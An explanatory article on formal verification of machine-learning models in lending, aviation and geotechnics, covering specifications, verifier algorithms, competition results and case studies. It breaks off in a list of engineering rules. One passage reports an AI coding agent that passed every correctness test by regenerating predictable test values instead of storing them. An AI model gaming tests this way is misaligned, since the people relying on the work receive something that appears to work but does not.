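# Formal verification of machine-learning decisions in regulated domains, and the gap between specifications and real-world behaviour

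## What does it mean to prove something about a machine-learning decision?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs for ordinary programs since the 1960s. Proofs about machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote, are much newer.

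Suppose a bank uses a model trained on its past loans to score applicants on two numbers, their yearly income and existing debt, and lends to anyone who scores 600 or more. Mathematics can in principle give exact answers to several questions about this model, covering every possible applicant. Does the score ever rise when debt rises and income stays the same? Could a $50 error in the recorded income turn an approval into a refusal? Does the score always stay between 300 and 850? But no one can prove whether the bank lends to the right people until someone has defined "the right people" with a formula.

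In regulated domains such as lending and aviation, whoever makes a decision must be able to justify it, sometimes to an authority such as a bank supervisor or an aviation regulator, and sometimes to the person affected. A US lender that turns down an applicant, for example, must give reasons, known as adverse-action reasons. A good average record does not satisfy this duty, because the applicant wants to know why their own application was refused.

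### A trained model is a fixed function

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the past data. Then the adjusting stops. What remains is an ordinary mathematical function, which Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, write as

M : X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y

where each X is the set of values that one feature (income, say) can take and Y is the set of possible outputs. The bank's model is such a function with two features, and a proof about it is a proof about that function. If the bank retrains the model next year it has a new function, and it has to do the proof again.

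Sharma and Wehrheim also give a small example of how a model can pass every available test and still misbehave. Their data set holds five loan applicants, with each one's income in thousands of dollars, number of children, length of current contract and the loan granted. In these five rows a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A decision tree (a model made of nested yes-or-no questions) could learn the following rules from them:

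- If the contract length is under 10, an income below 30 gets no loan and any other income gets a high one.
- If the contract length is 10 or more, an income below 50 gets a medium loan and any other income gets a high one.

The tree gives the right answer for all five applicants. But someone with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9 gets a high loan, while the same person with a contract length of 10 gets a medium one. None of the five applicants has both a short contract and an income of 30 or more, so testing the tree on them could not have exposed the problem.

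The same tree is simple enough for us to prove by hand that more income never means a smaller loan. Rising income changes the answer only once, from nothing to high for contracts under 10 and from medium to high for all others. Every applicant falls into one of these two cases, so the proof covers all incomes, including those nobody has tried.

Trying every input is rarely a practical alternative to proof. If income and debt each range from zero to $200,000 in whole dollars, there are about forty billion possible applicants, which a computer could check. With four such inputs, there are more than 10²¹, which is too many. Because each test checks only one input, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls standard testing fundamentally insufficient for uses such as avionics software and medical diagnosis.

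### The general form of a property

Most of the statements that people prove about trained models have the same shape:

for all x in D, f(x) lies in S

Here f is the model, D is a region of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. For the bank, D could be all applicants with income and debt between zero and $200,000, and S all scores from 300 to 850. A property states that f gives an output in S for every input in D, and a system's specification is the full set of properties it has to satisfy. A counterexample is an input in D whose output falls outside S. Programs called verifiers generally search for a counterexample, and if they can show that none exists, they have proved the property. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside D, such as an applicant with $300,000 of debt.

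**Local robustness** is the property that small changes to one given input do not change the decision. Suppose an applicant with an income of $52,000 and a debt of $9,000 scores above 600. D is then every application that differs from this one by at most $50 in either number, and S is every score of 600 or more. In the more general notation of Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, the property for a given input x is

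for all x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′)

where f now gives the decision instead of the score, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest change that should make no difference. The guarantee is local because it covers the neighbourhood of one applicant, and the next applicant needs another proof. Nor can it hold for everyone. As long as the bank approves some people and refuses others, there is a cutoff, and an applicant sitting just above it will lose the loan over a small change however good the model is.

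Alberti and colleagues explain why research has nevertheless concentrated on robustness. With images or text, specifying the right output for every input is impractical and perhaps impossible, while "small changes should not matter" makes sense for any input. Loan data are easier to write specifications for, because the columns have meanings and people have expectations about them that go beyond robustness.

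**Monotonicity** is one of those expectations. It is the property that raising one input, with all else equal, can move the output in only one direction. For the bank:

for all x and x′ in D with the same income, if x′ has at least as much debt as x, then f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Monotonicity compares two applicants where the general form has one, but it fits that form if the pair is treated as a single input and f(x) − f(x′) as the output. The property is then that this output is never negative. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) uses two linked copies of the network in much the same way, and shows that for networks of a common type, checking monotonicity is in the same complexity class as certifying robustness.

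The words "all else equal" make this property what Sharma and Wehrheim call weak monotonicity. In their strong version, a higher income must never bring a smaller loan, whatever happens to the other features. Few banks would want the strong version, since it would forbid them to refuse a heavily indebted high earner while lending to a modest earner who owes nothing. Somebody has to choose between the two versions, because both are reasonable readings of "people who earn more should get larger loans".

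Monotonicity matters to lenders largely because they have a duty to give reasons for their decisions. If a model sometimes raises an applicant's score for having more debt, "your debt was too high" may be a false explanation of a refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that models that violate such basic expectations cannot supply reasonable explanations, and that monotonicity, where it applies, should be a general requirement for credit models. According to *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023), a model that is not monotonic in late payments could give better scores to customers whose payments are longer overdue, and other customers might withhold a payment to improve their scores. Monotonicity does not ensure fairness between groups. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*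 (2026), which is motivated by credit scoring, points out that the constraint fixes the direction of each feature's effect but does not control error rates across groups.

### Sound, complete, and complete again

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A certificate from an unsound verifier is unreliable, because the property it certifies may be false. A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Completeness is easier to give up than soundness. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes incomplete methods that work on a simplified approximation of the model. These methods are still sound and can be used on larger models, but they raise false alarms, so a bank might fail to get a proof for a model that does have the required property. Complete methods avoid these false alarms but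 are harder to use on large models.

Definitions of completeness vary a little. *Hyperlyve* (2026) defines it to mean that every violation the verifier reports is a real violation of the specification. For a sound verifier that always reaches a verdict, this is equivalent to the usual meaning, that the verifier can prove every true property. But a verifier that may answer "unknown" can meet the *Hyperlyve* definition and still leave many true properties unproved.

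Completeness means something different for specifications than for verifiers. A specification is complete if no unacceptable behaviour can satisfy it. Suppose the bank requires that more debt never raises the score, that more income never lowers it, that a $50 error never changes a decision, and that scores stay between 300 and 850. A model that gives every applicant a passing score of 700 satisfies all four requirements. A sound and complete verifier would prove all four, but the bank would approve every applicant.

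Real specifications can be too weak to rule out a flawed model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) verifies models of how ground slides sideways in an earthquake, and describes its specifications as necessary but not sufficient conditions. A model could satisfy all of them and still have learned patterns that make no physical sense.

### Verification and validation

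Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarising the distinction in 1984 as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its two definitions from the ISO 9000 quality standard, and they differ from each other by only a few words. Verification confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

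A formal proof verifies that a program meets its specification. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) shows how little this can establish. In his example, someone who wants a program that factors numbers specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C, so that 14 gives 1 and 14, can be proved to meet this specification. If the programmer adds the condition that neither answer may be 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. Smith concluded that computer scientists should call such results proofs of "relative consistency" rather than proofs of correctness, since they show only that two formal descriptions agree. He still thought them useful, because trying to construct a proof forces people to spell out their assumptions and often exposes mistakes.

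A verifier receives the specification as input, but not the plain-language request it was written from, so it can't detect a mismatch between the two. *claimcheck* (2026) includes a set of examples in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and every example the researchers had labelled defective passed verification.

Validation is also harder to automate than verification. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, observes that checking a program against a sufficiently precise specification is entirely objective, so a machine could do it. Validation means judging whether anyone has overlooked a requirement or misunderstood the setting in which the system will work, and two competent people can disagree about both. In the bank's case, a proof that the score never rises with debt settles whether the model has that property, but people can still disagree about whether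 the property is enough.

### The links between a purpose and the world

Between the reason for a rule and what happens to an applicant there are four steps, and each can fail on its own.

| Link | What can break | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to formal statement | Specification gap: the formula leaves out or distorts what the rule is for | The bank wants borrowers who can repay, but its properties also allow a score of 700 for everyone |
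| Formal statement to mathematical model | The model violates a property and the check misses it | Tests on past applicants pass, and one untried pair breaks monotonicity |
| Mathematical model to running program | Implementation gap: the program computes something other than the function in the proof | The live system feeds in monthly income where the model expects yearly income |
| Running program to world | A false environment assumption, meaning a statement about the world on which the proof depends | The applicant owes money to a relative, and no credit file records it |

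A proof secures only the second link. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about software in general in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They argue that a sound proof shows that a program meets its requirements under a fixed set of assumptions about the environment, but that nobody can generally certify that the requirements match what people want or that the assumptions match the world. In one of their cases, both the requirements and the assumptions fell short. An AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, but only because the test values were predictable and its program could regenerate them on the fly instead of storing them. More realistic test values would have corrected the assumptions, but the requirements would still have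 omitted that the program must store the values it is given, which Krentsel and colleagues admit nobody had thought to write down.

The first link can also fail because the specified property is too strict. Wurm discusses non-interference, which requires that an output not depend on a secret input at all. This property is easy to state, and a lender might want it for some sensitive fact about applicants. But a network trained on data in which the secret correlates with anything else will fail it, typically by a margin far too small to matter. Practitioners want the output not to depend *appreciably* on the secret, and Wurm places that property a level higher in computational difficulty.

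The third link gets less attention than it deserves. Verifiers usually work on a copy of the network in a standard exchange format. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that most publications assume a guarantee about the copy extends to the original. The two can differ, for example in how they round numbers. Alberti and colleagues add that deployed systems commonly rescale inputs before the network receives them, a step that many proofs don't cover because it happens outside the network.

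For the last link there is a compact formula, which goes back to work that Zave and Michael Jackson published in 1997. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

In this formula, D now stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world. D and S together must guarantee R. If D is false, R can fail even when the system meets S perfectly. Easterbrook's example is a door that opens for a valid password. The requirement is that only authorised people get in, and the specification guarantees this as long as those people keep their passwords to themselves. The lock might work well in an office but fail in a care home where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

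The assumptions behind learned models are often harder to find, because many of them are implicit in the training data. Bennaceur and colleagues searched for them by testing an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrians and the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. The researchers counted a failure against the system only if it happened inside the operational domain, the declared conditions under which the system is meant to work. But they treated extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not defined the limits of that domain carefully enough.

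## How does a verifier prove a property of a trained model?

Most research on proofs about trained models concerns neural networks, which consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a sum z. In many of the networks studied, the unit then applies a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z). The unit is on and outputs z when z is positive, and otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

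If the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the applicant's features, and school algebra is enough to check it. But the pattern varies between applicants, and a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

A network with two units is enough to show the main methods. Suppose the bank rescales income x₁ and debt x₂ so that both lie between 0 and 1, and its network computes a score y as follows:

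h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The bank would like to prove that the score never exceeds 1 and that more debt never raises it.

### Intervals and cases

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges of h₁ and h₂ gives a score between 0 and 2.

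This bound is sound, because no applicant can score more than 2, but it doesn't settle whether the score can exceed 1. It is loose because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although both depend on the same applicant. h₁ reaches 1 only if the applicant has no debt, while h₂ reaches 1 only if the debt is as large as possible. The error grows with depth. In the experiments in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replacing tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of a network moved the final bounds by less than 6 in a four-layer network and by as much as 792 in a six-layer one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but still work well in practice.

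The exact answer comes from going through the four on/off patterns one by one.

| h₁ | h₂ | Applicants with this pattern | Score y | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

Every applicant falls into one of these rows, so the score never exceeds 1, and the bank has its first proof.

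The table also shows that the property about debt is false. With h₁ off and h₂ on, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which rises with debt. One counterexample is an applicant with an income of 0.5 whose score rises from 0 to 0.4 when their debt rises from 0.5 to 0.9. More income never lowers the score, because x₁ never appears with a minus sign in the score column and the score doesn't jump at the boundaries between patterns.

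### Handing the cases to a solver

Nobody can write out such a table for a network with hundreds of units, so verifiers use general-purpose solvers such as SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. The verifier gives the solver the ranges of the inputs, the definition of the network and the opposite of the property, in this case y > 1. Each ReLU becomes a constraint that either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved. For the debt property, the verifier gives the solver two linked copies of the network, one for each applicant being compared.

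On a network of 300 units, a solver that splits every either-or constraint at the start faces up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and four co-authors presented in 2017, was an early way to avoid this. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by letting a candidate solution temporarily violate some of the ReLU constraints and repairing them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks of 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

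Mixed-integer programming is an alternative to SMT. It adds to each unit a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and replaces the ReLU with plain inequalities. For h₁ they are:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₁ ≤ a, h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a

These inequalities force h₁ to equal x₁ − x₂ when a = 1 and zero when a = 0. An optimiser can then search for the highest possible score. It typically starts by letting the switches take fractional values such as 0.5, which makes the problem easy to solve but gives too high an answer, here 1.5. It then fixes switches at 0 or 1 until it reaches the true maximum of 1.

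### Better bounds, and branch-and-bound

The same 1.5 comes out of a much cheaper calculation, which a method called CROWN uses. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For both units in the bank's network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Adding these cancels the debt term, x₂, and gives y ≤ x₁ + ½, which is at most 1.5. Interval bounds miss this cancellation because they keep only a lowest and a highest value for each unit, whereas CROWN keeps a formula in terms of the original inputs.

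For a lower bound, any line λz with a slope λ between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. If both slopes are 1, the bound is y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which allows scores down to −1, while if both are 0, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α-CROWN refinement adjusts the slopes of all the units by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, to make the bounds as tight as it can.

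Bounds like these are fast but incomplete, so a verifier can combine them with splitting into cases, which is complete but slow. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound for each case and splits the case in two only if the bound is too loose to settle it. On the bank's network, it works as follows.

1. The bound for all applicants is 1.5, which is too high, so the verifier splits on h₁.
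2. If h₁ is off, the score is just h₂, which is at most 1. This case is closed.
3. If h₁ is on, the score is x₁ − x₂ + h₂. The line bound for h₂ gives at most 1.5 again, so the verifier splits this case on h₂.
4. If h₂ is off the score is x₁ − x₂, and if it is on the score is 2x₁ − 1. Both are at most 1, and the proof is complete.

The proof needed three final cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in a bigger network. If a bound closes a case after the verifier has fixed 10 of 300 units, the verifier avoids checking up to 2²⁹⁰ patterns separately.

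The strongest verifiers today work this way. α,β-CROWN includes the on/off decisions in its calculation of bounds, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases in parallel without solving a separate optimisation problem for each. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of on and off units it has found to be impossible, so it never explores them again. For networks with only a few inputs, some verifiers split the ranges of the inputs instead of the units.

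### Why some proofs may always be slow

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 means true and 0 means false, max(0, c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so one ReLU can check one clause. A few more units force the inputs to be 0 or 1. The network then has an input that passes every check exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every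 3-SAT formula quickly. VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, includes 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. The right answers are known in advance, so the organisers can use these networks to test the verifiers for bugs.

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the worst case has to be. For that, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This would have meant that the time for complete verification grows exponentially with the number of units. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. *Scaling Neural Network Verification*, from June 2026, stated that a complete verifier must use a search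 that is exponential in the worst case, a claim that has now lost its main support.

Verifiers have not become any faster as a result. Verification is still NP-complete, and because P versus NP is open, there may be no polynomial-time algorithm for it. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a faster one for networks, because translating a network's weights and arithmetic into a logical formula can take far more variables than the network has units, which may cancel the speedup. Branch-and-bound, the method that verifiers use, can still take exponential time in the worst case.

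### Decision trees and boosted trees

A single decision tree needs no such search. Every question in it compares one feature with one threshold, so the applicants who reach a given leaf form a box, such as "income from 0.3 to 0.6 and debt under 0.5", and all get the same output. A program can prove that the score stays in some range by visiting each leaf once, and can prove monotonicity by comparing pairs of leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about half a million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly.

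Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds, so an applicant's score depends on one leaf from each. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, so verification can be hard again. It is NP-hard in the worst case because a 3-SAT formula can be turned into a set of trees, one for each clause. Each tree asks three questions and outputs 1 if its clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the total can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution.

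Even so, boosted trees are often easier to check than networks of similar accuracy. Most combinations of leaves are impossible, for example because one tree requires a debt under 0.3 and another requires a debt over 0.5, and a program can detect this by comparing the two ranges. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point, which is not true of most shapes, so a verifier can build up combinations by checking pairs. If no single tree's output ever rises with debt, neither does their sum, so a verifier can prove monotonicity by checking the trees one at a time. This method is sound but incomplete, since a rise in one tree might be cancelled by a larger fall in another. The two kinds of model differ enough that the verification platform of Alberti and colleagues converts networks and some other models into a common format but handles boosted trees separately.

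### What verifiers can handle now

The best public measure of progress is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries with an average limit of about 140 seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bounds without any splitting, solved 46%.

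Verifiers have become much better since Reluplex. On the ACAS Xu networks, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and many queries took only about two seconds. Results on other problems vary widely.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
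| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the region also matters, and it ranges from a single pixel in some VGG-16 queries to all 150,528 pixel values in others. So does the choice of images, since the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude those for which a simple method could already prove the property.

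A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, which looks too good. The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images for which they could find one, so an incorrect proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The winner's 61.5% is the safer figure for what can be proved about these transformers.

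Eight of the 13 tools, including ACT and the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs, and the organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers and solved 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

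Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every pixel classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove the result robust for 66.0%. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 queries were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

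Memory also limits verification. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* describes a single layer whose weights take up 4 gigabytes and whose bounds took about 27 gigabytes to compute. Splitting the whole calculation across two GPUs halved that memory use but gave looser bounds in deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% in tests on other wide networks.

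### Why language models are mostly out of reach

Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They list scaling to large models as a persistent gap and leave large language models to future research. Work from 2026 has begun to address language models, but only small ones and narrow properties.

Language models are hard to verify partly because they are built on transformers, whose central operation, attention, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier can bound a ReLU with straight lines, but a product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and a flat plane can be a loose bound on it. For example, if q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q and k are each valid upper bounds on qk, but at q = 0.9 and k = 0.1 the first bound gives 0.9 when the true product is 0.09. Taking the smaller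 of the two bounds would be more accurate, but the result is no longer a flat plane, and the number of planes to track then grows exponentially from layer to layer. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) avoid this problem by using a ReLU to express the smaller of two planes, so that existing ReLU bounds apply. Their method raised fewer false alarms than earlier ones on most tasks. They tested it on small transformers, such as TinyBERT, that classify text as positive or negative, and they describe the verification of transformers as still at a very early stage.

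In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended verification to the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. To their knowledge, this was the first reported end-to-end verification at that scale. The guarantee covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. By their own calibration, the changes they typically use are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the guarantee does not cover a user replacing one word with another. Their results across several layers also rely on an error term that they estimate by sampling and then enlarge by a safety factor, so these results are strong evidence rather than strict proofs. On the next larger GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per example and certified 41% of cases, although a search found no violations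 in 91%.

Long texts are another obstacle, because most methods need more computation as the text grows. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives guarantees that hold for text of any length, for models that read it into a memory of fixed size. The models tested had two layers. When the text could be any sequence of words from a given set, the guarantee was informative mainly if the set contained a single word.

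Specifications for text would be hard to write even with unlimited computing power, because nobody has a formula for "every request for medical advice" or "a safe answer". The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP shows how researchers currently work around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a medical question or not. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers, and use the verifier to check whether the small network gives the same answer throughout the box. The top two tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language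 model that produces the 30 numbers.

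## Which properties have been proved for models meant for regulated use?

Many of the best-documented attempts to verify a model for regulated use come from aviation. One is ForMuLA, a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, which published its report in April 2023. The project used as its example a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are used for maintenance on the ground. With good estimates, an airline could replace a bearing when it is wearing out instead of on a fixed schedule.

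### The remaining life of a bearing

The network reads a window of sensor measurements from successive moments and returns a single number, the remaining useful life. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements for this number into properties. One of them is stability, a version of local robustness for models that output a quantity instead of a decision. In symbols:

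for all x and x′ in D, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest change in the estimate that engineers will accept. Another property is monotonicity. Kirov and colleagues use the word in a special sense, for the sequence of values that one wear indicator takes within the window, not for how the estimate responds to a single input.

These properties are global, meaning they cover every possible window. To make them manageable for existing verifiers, Kirov and colleagues replaced each one with a set of local properties, one for each window in their test data. They first computed bounds on the network's output for inputs near each window. When the bounds were too loose to show whether the property held, they ran random simulations to look for a counterexample. If the simulations found none, the property remained undecided for that window.

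The local proofs cover only inputs near the test data, so they don't cover a bearing that wears in a way no test bearing did. Kirov and colleagues call their set of local properties representative, but they left deriving bounds on how well it approximates the global properties for future work.

Collins has also published the networks and properties for other researchers to try (Kirov and Rollini, 2024, *Benchmark*). They were still part of the VNN-COMP competition in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list three networks of different sizes and give the ranges for the properties. The robustness properties allow 2 to 16 of the inputs to change by 5 to 40%, while every other measurement in the window keeps its exact test value. The "if-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. These come closest to requiring a correct estimate. A network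 that estimated 1,000 hours for every bearing would be perfectly stable, but it would fail an if-then property that requires an estimate below 100 hours for badly worn bearings.

The bearing network is therefore a demonstration and a benchmark, which Collins presents as a realistic example for future avionics. Even a fully verified estimator would have a limited role at present. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), which describes a similar estimator for jet engines, notes that authorities let health monitoring count towards maintenance only for tasks that do not affect safety. The structure of that model would allow a solver to check properties such as monotonicity, but nobody has run the solver, so these properties have not been proved.

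### Fast substitutes for physics models

Airbus has a different reason to want neural networks. According to *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), the physics models that the company's engineers trust and authorities have validated often need too much memory and computing power to run on board. A small network trained to imitate such a model, called a surrogate, could replace it.

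In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues verified a surrogate that predicts stress in parts of an aircraft's structure. It takes 216 loads as inputs, has two hidden layers of 165 units each, and returns 81 stress values. The property, which Airbus's structural experts helped set, is again a form of stability. If every load changes by up to 5%, each stress above 10 (in the model's scaled units) may change by at most 5%, and each stress of 10 or less may change by at most 1. Ducoffe and colleagues call this the "bow tie" after the shape of the allowed region on a graph.

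Three methods checked the property in sequence at 1,000 test points. The first was a quick search for counterexamples, the second used CROWN's linear bounds, and the third applied mixed-integer programming, which is exact but slow, to whatever was left. For a lightly trained version of the network, the search refuted the property at 442 points, CROWN proved it at 554, and mixed-integer programming settled the remaining four. The whole run took 17 seconds, compared with 267 for the exact method alone. A version with much more training did no better, with the property refuted at 448 points and proved at 552.

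The property itself may account for part of the failure rate of about 45%. Suppose one load adds 100 to a stress and another takes away 60, leaving a stress of 40. If the first load grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 57 = 48, a rise of 20%. A surrogate that reproduced this physics perfectly would violate the bow tie. A counterexample therefore doesn't show that the network has learned something false, and Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits. The networks they tested were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was then developing. The proofs also don't cover loads between the test points.

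Researchers have also checked a surrogate model that predicts braking distance, the length of runway an aircraft needs to stop. The natural property to check is monotonicity, which means, for instance, that a faster landing should never give a shorter predicted distance. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the method, which divides the input space into regions and uses mixed-integer programming to determine whether monotonicity holds throughout each region, fails throughout it or fails in part of it. This gives more information than a single counterexample. If monotonicity failed throughout regions covering 2% of the space and in parts of regions covering another 5%, an engineer would know that the affected share was between 2% and 7%, and could split the mixed regions further to narrow the range.

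The braking network was a case study and was not in service, and monotonicity covers only part of what a pilot needs from it. Subtracting 200 metres from every estimate would not affect the network's monotonicity, but the aircraft might run off the runway. Ducoffe's slides concern a property that would rule out such underestimates, namely that the surrogate never predicts a shorter distance than the physics model it replaces.

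### Four engineering rules about moving ground

The clearest comparison between accuracy and compliance with rules comes from earthquake engineering. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. They predict whether the ground will slide sideways from the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), the slope, and the peak acceleration of the ground as a fraction of gravity, g. Kumar wrote four rules:

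- **A.** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading.
- **B.** Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **C.** If the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
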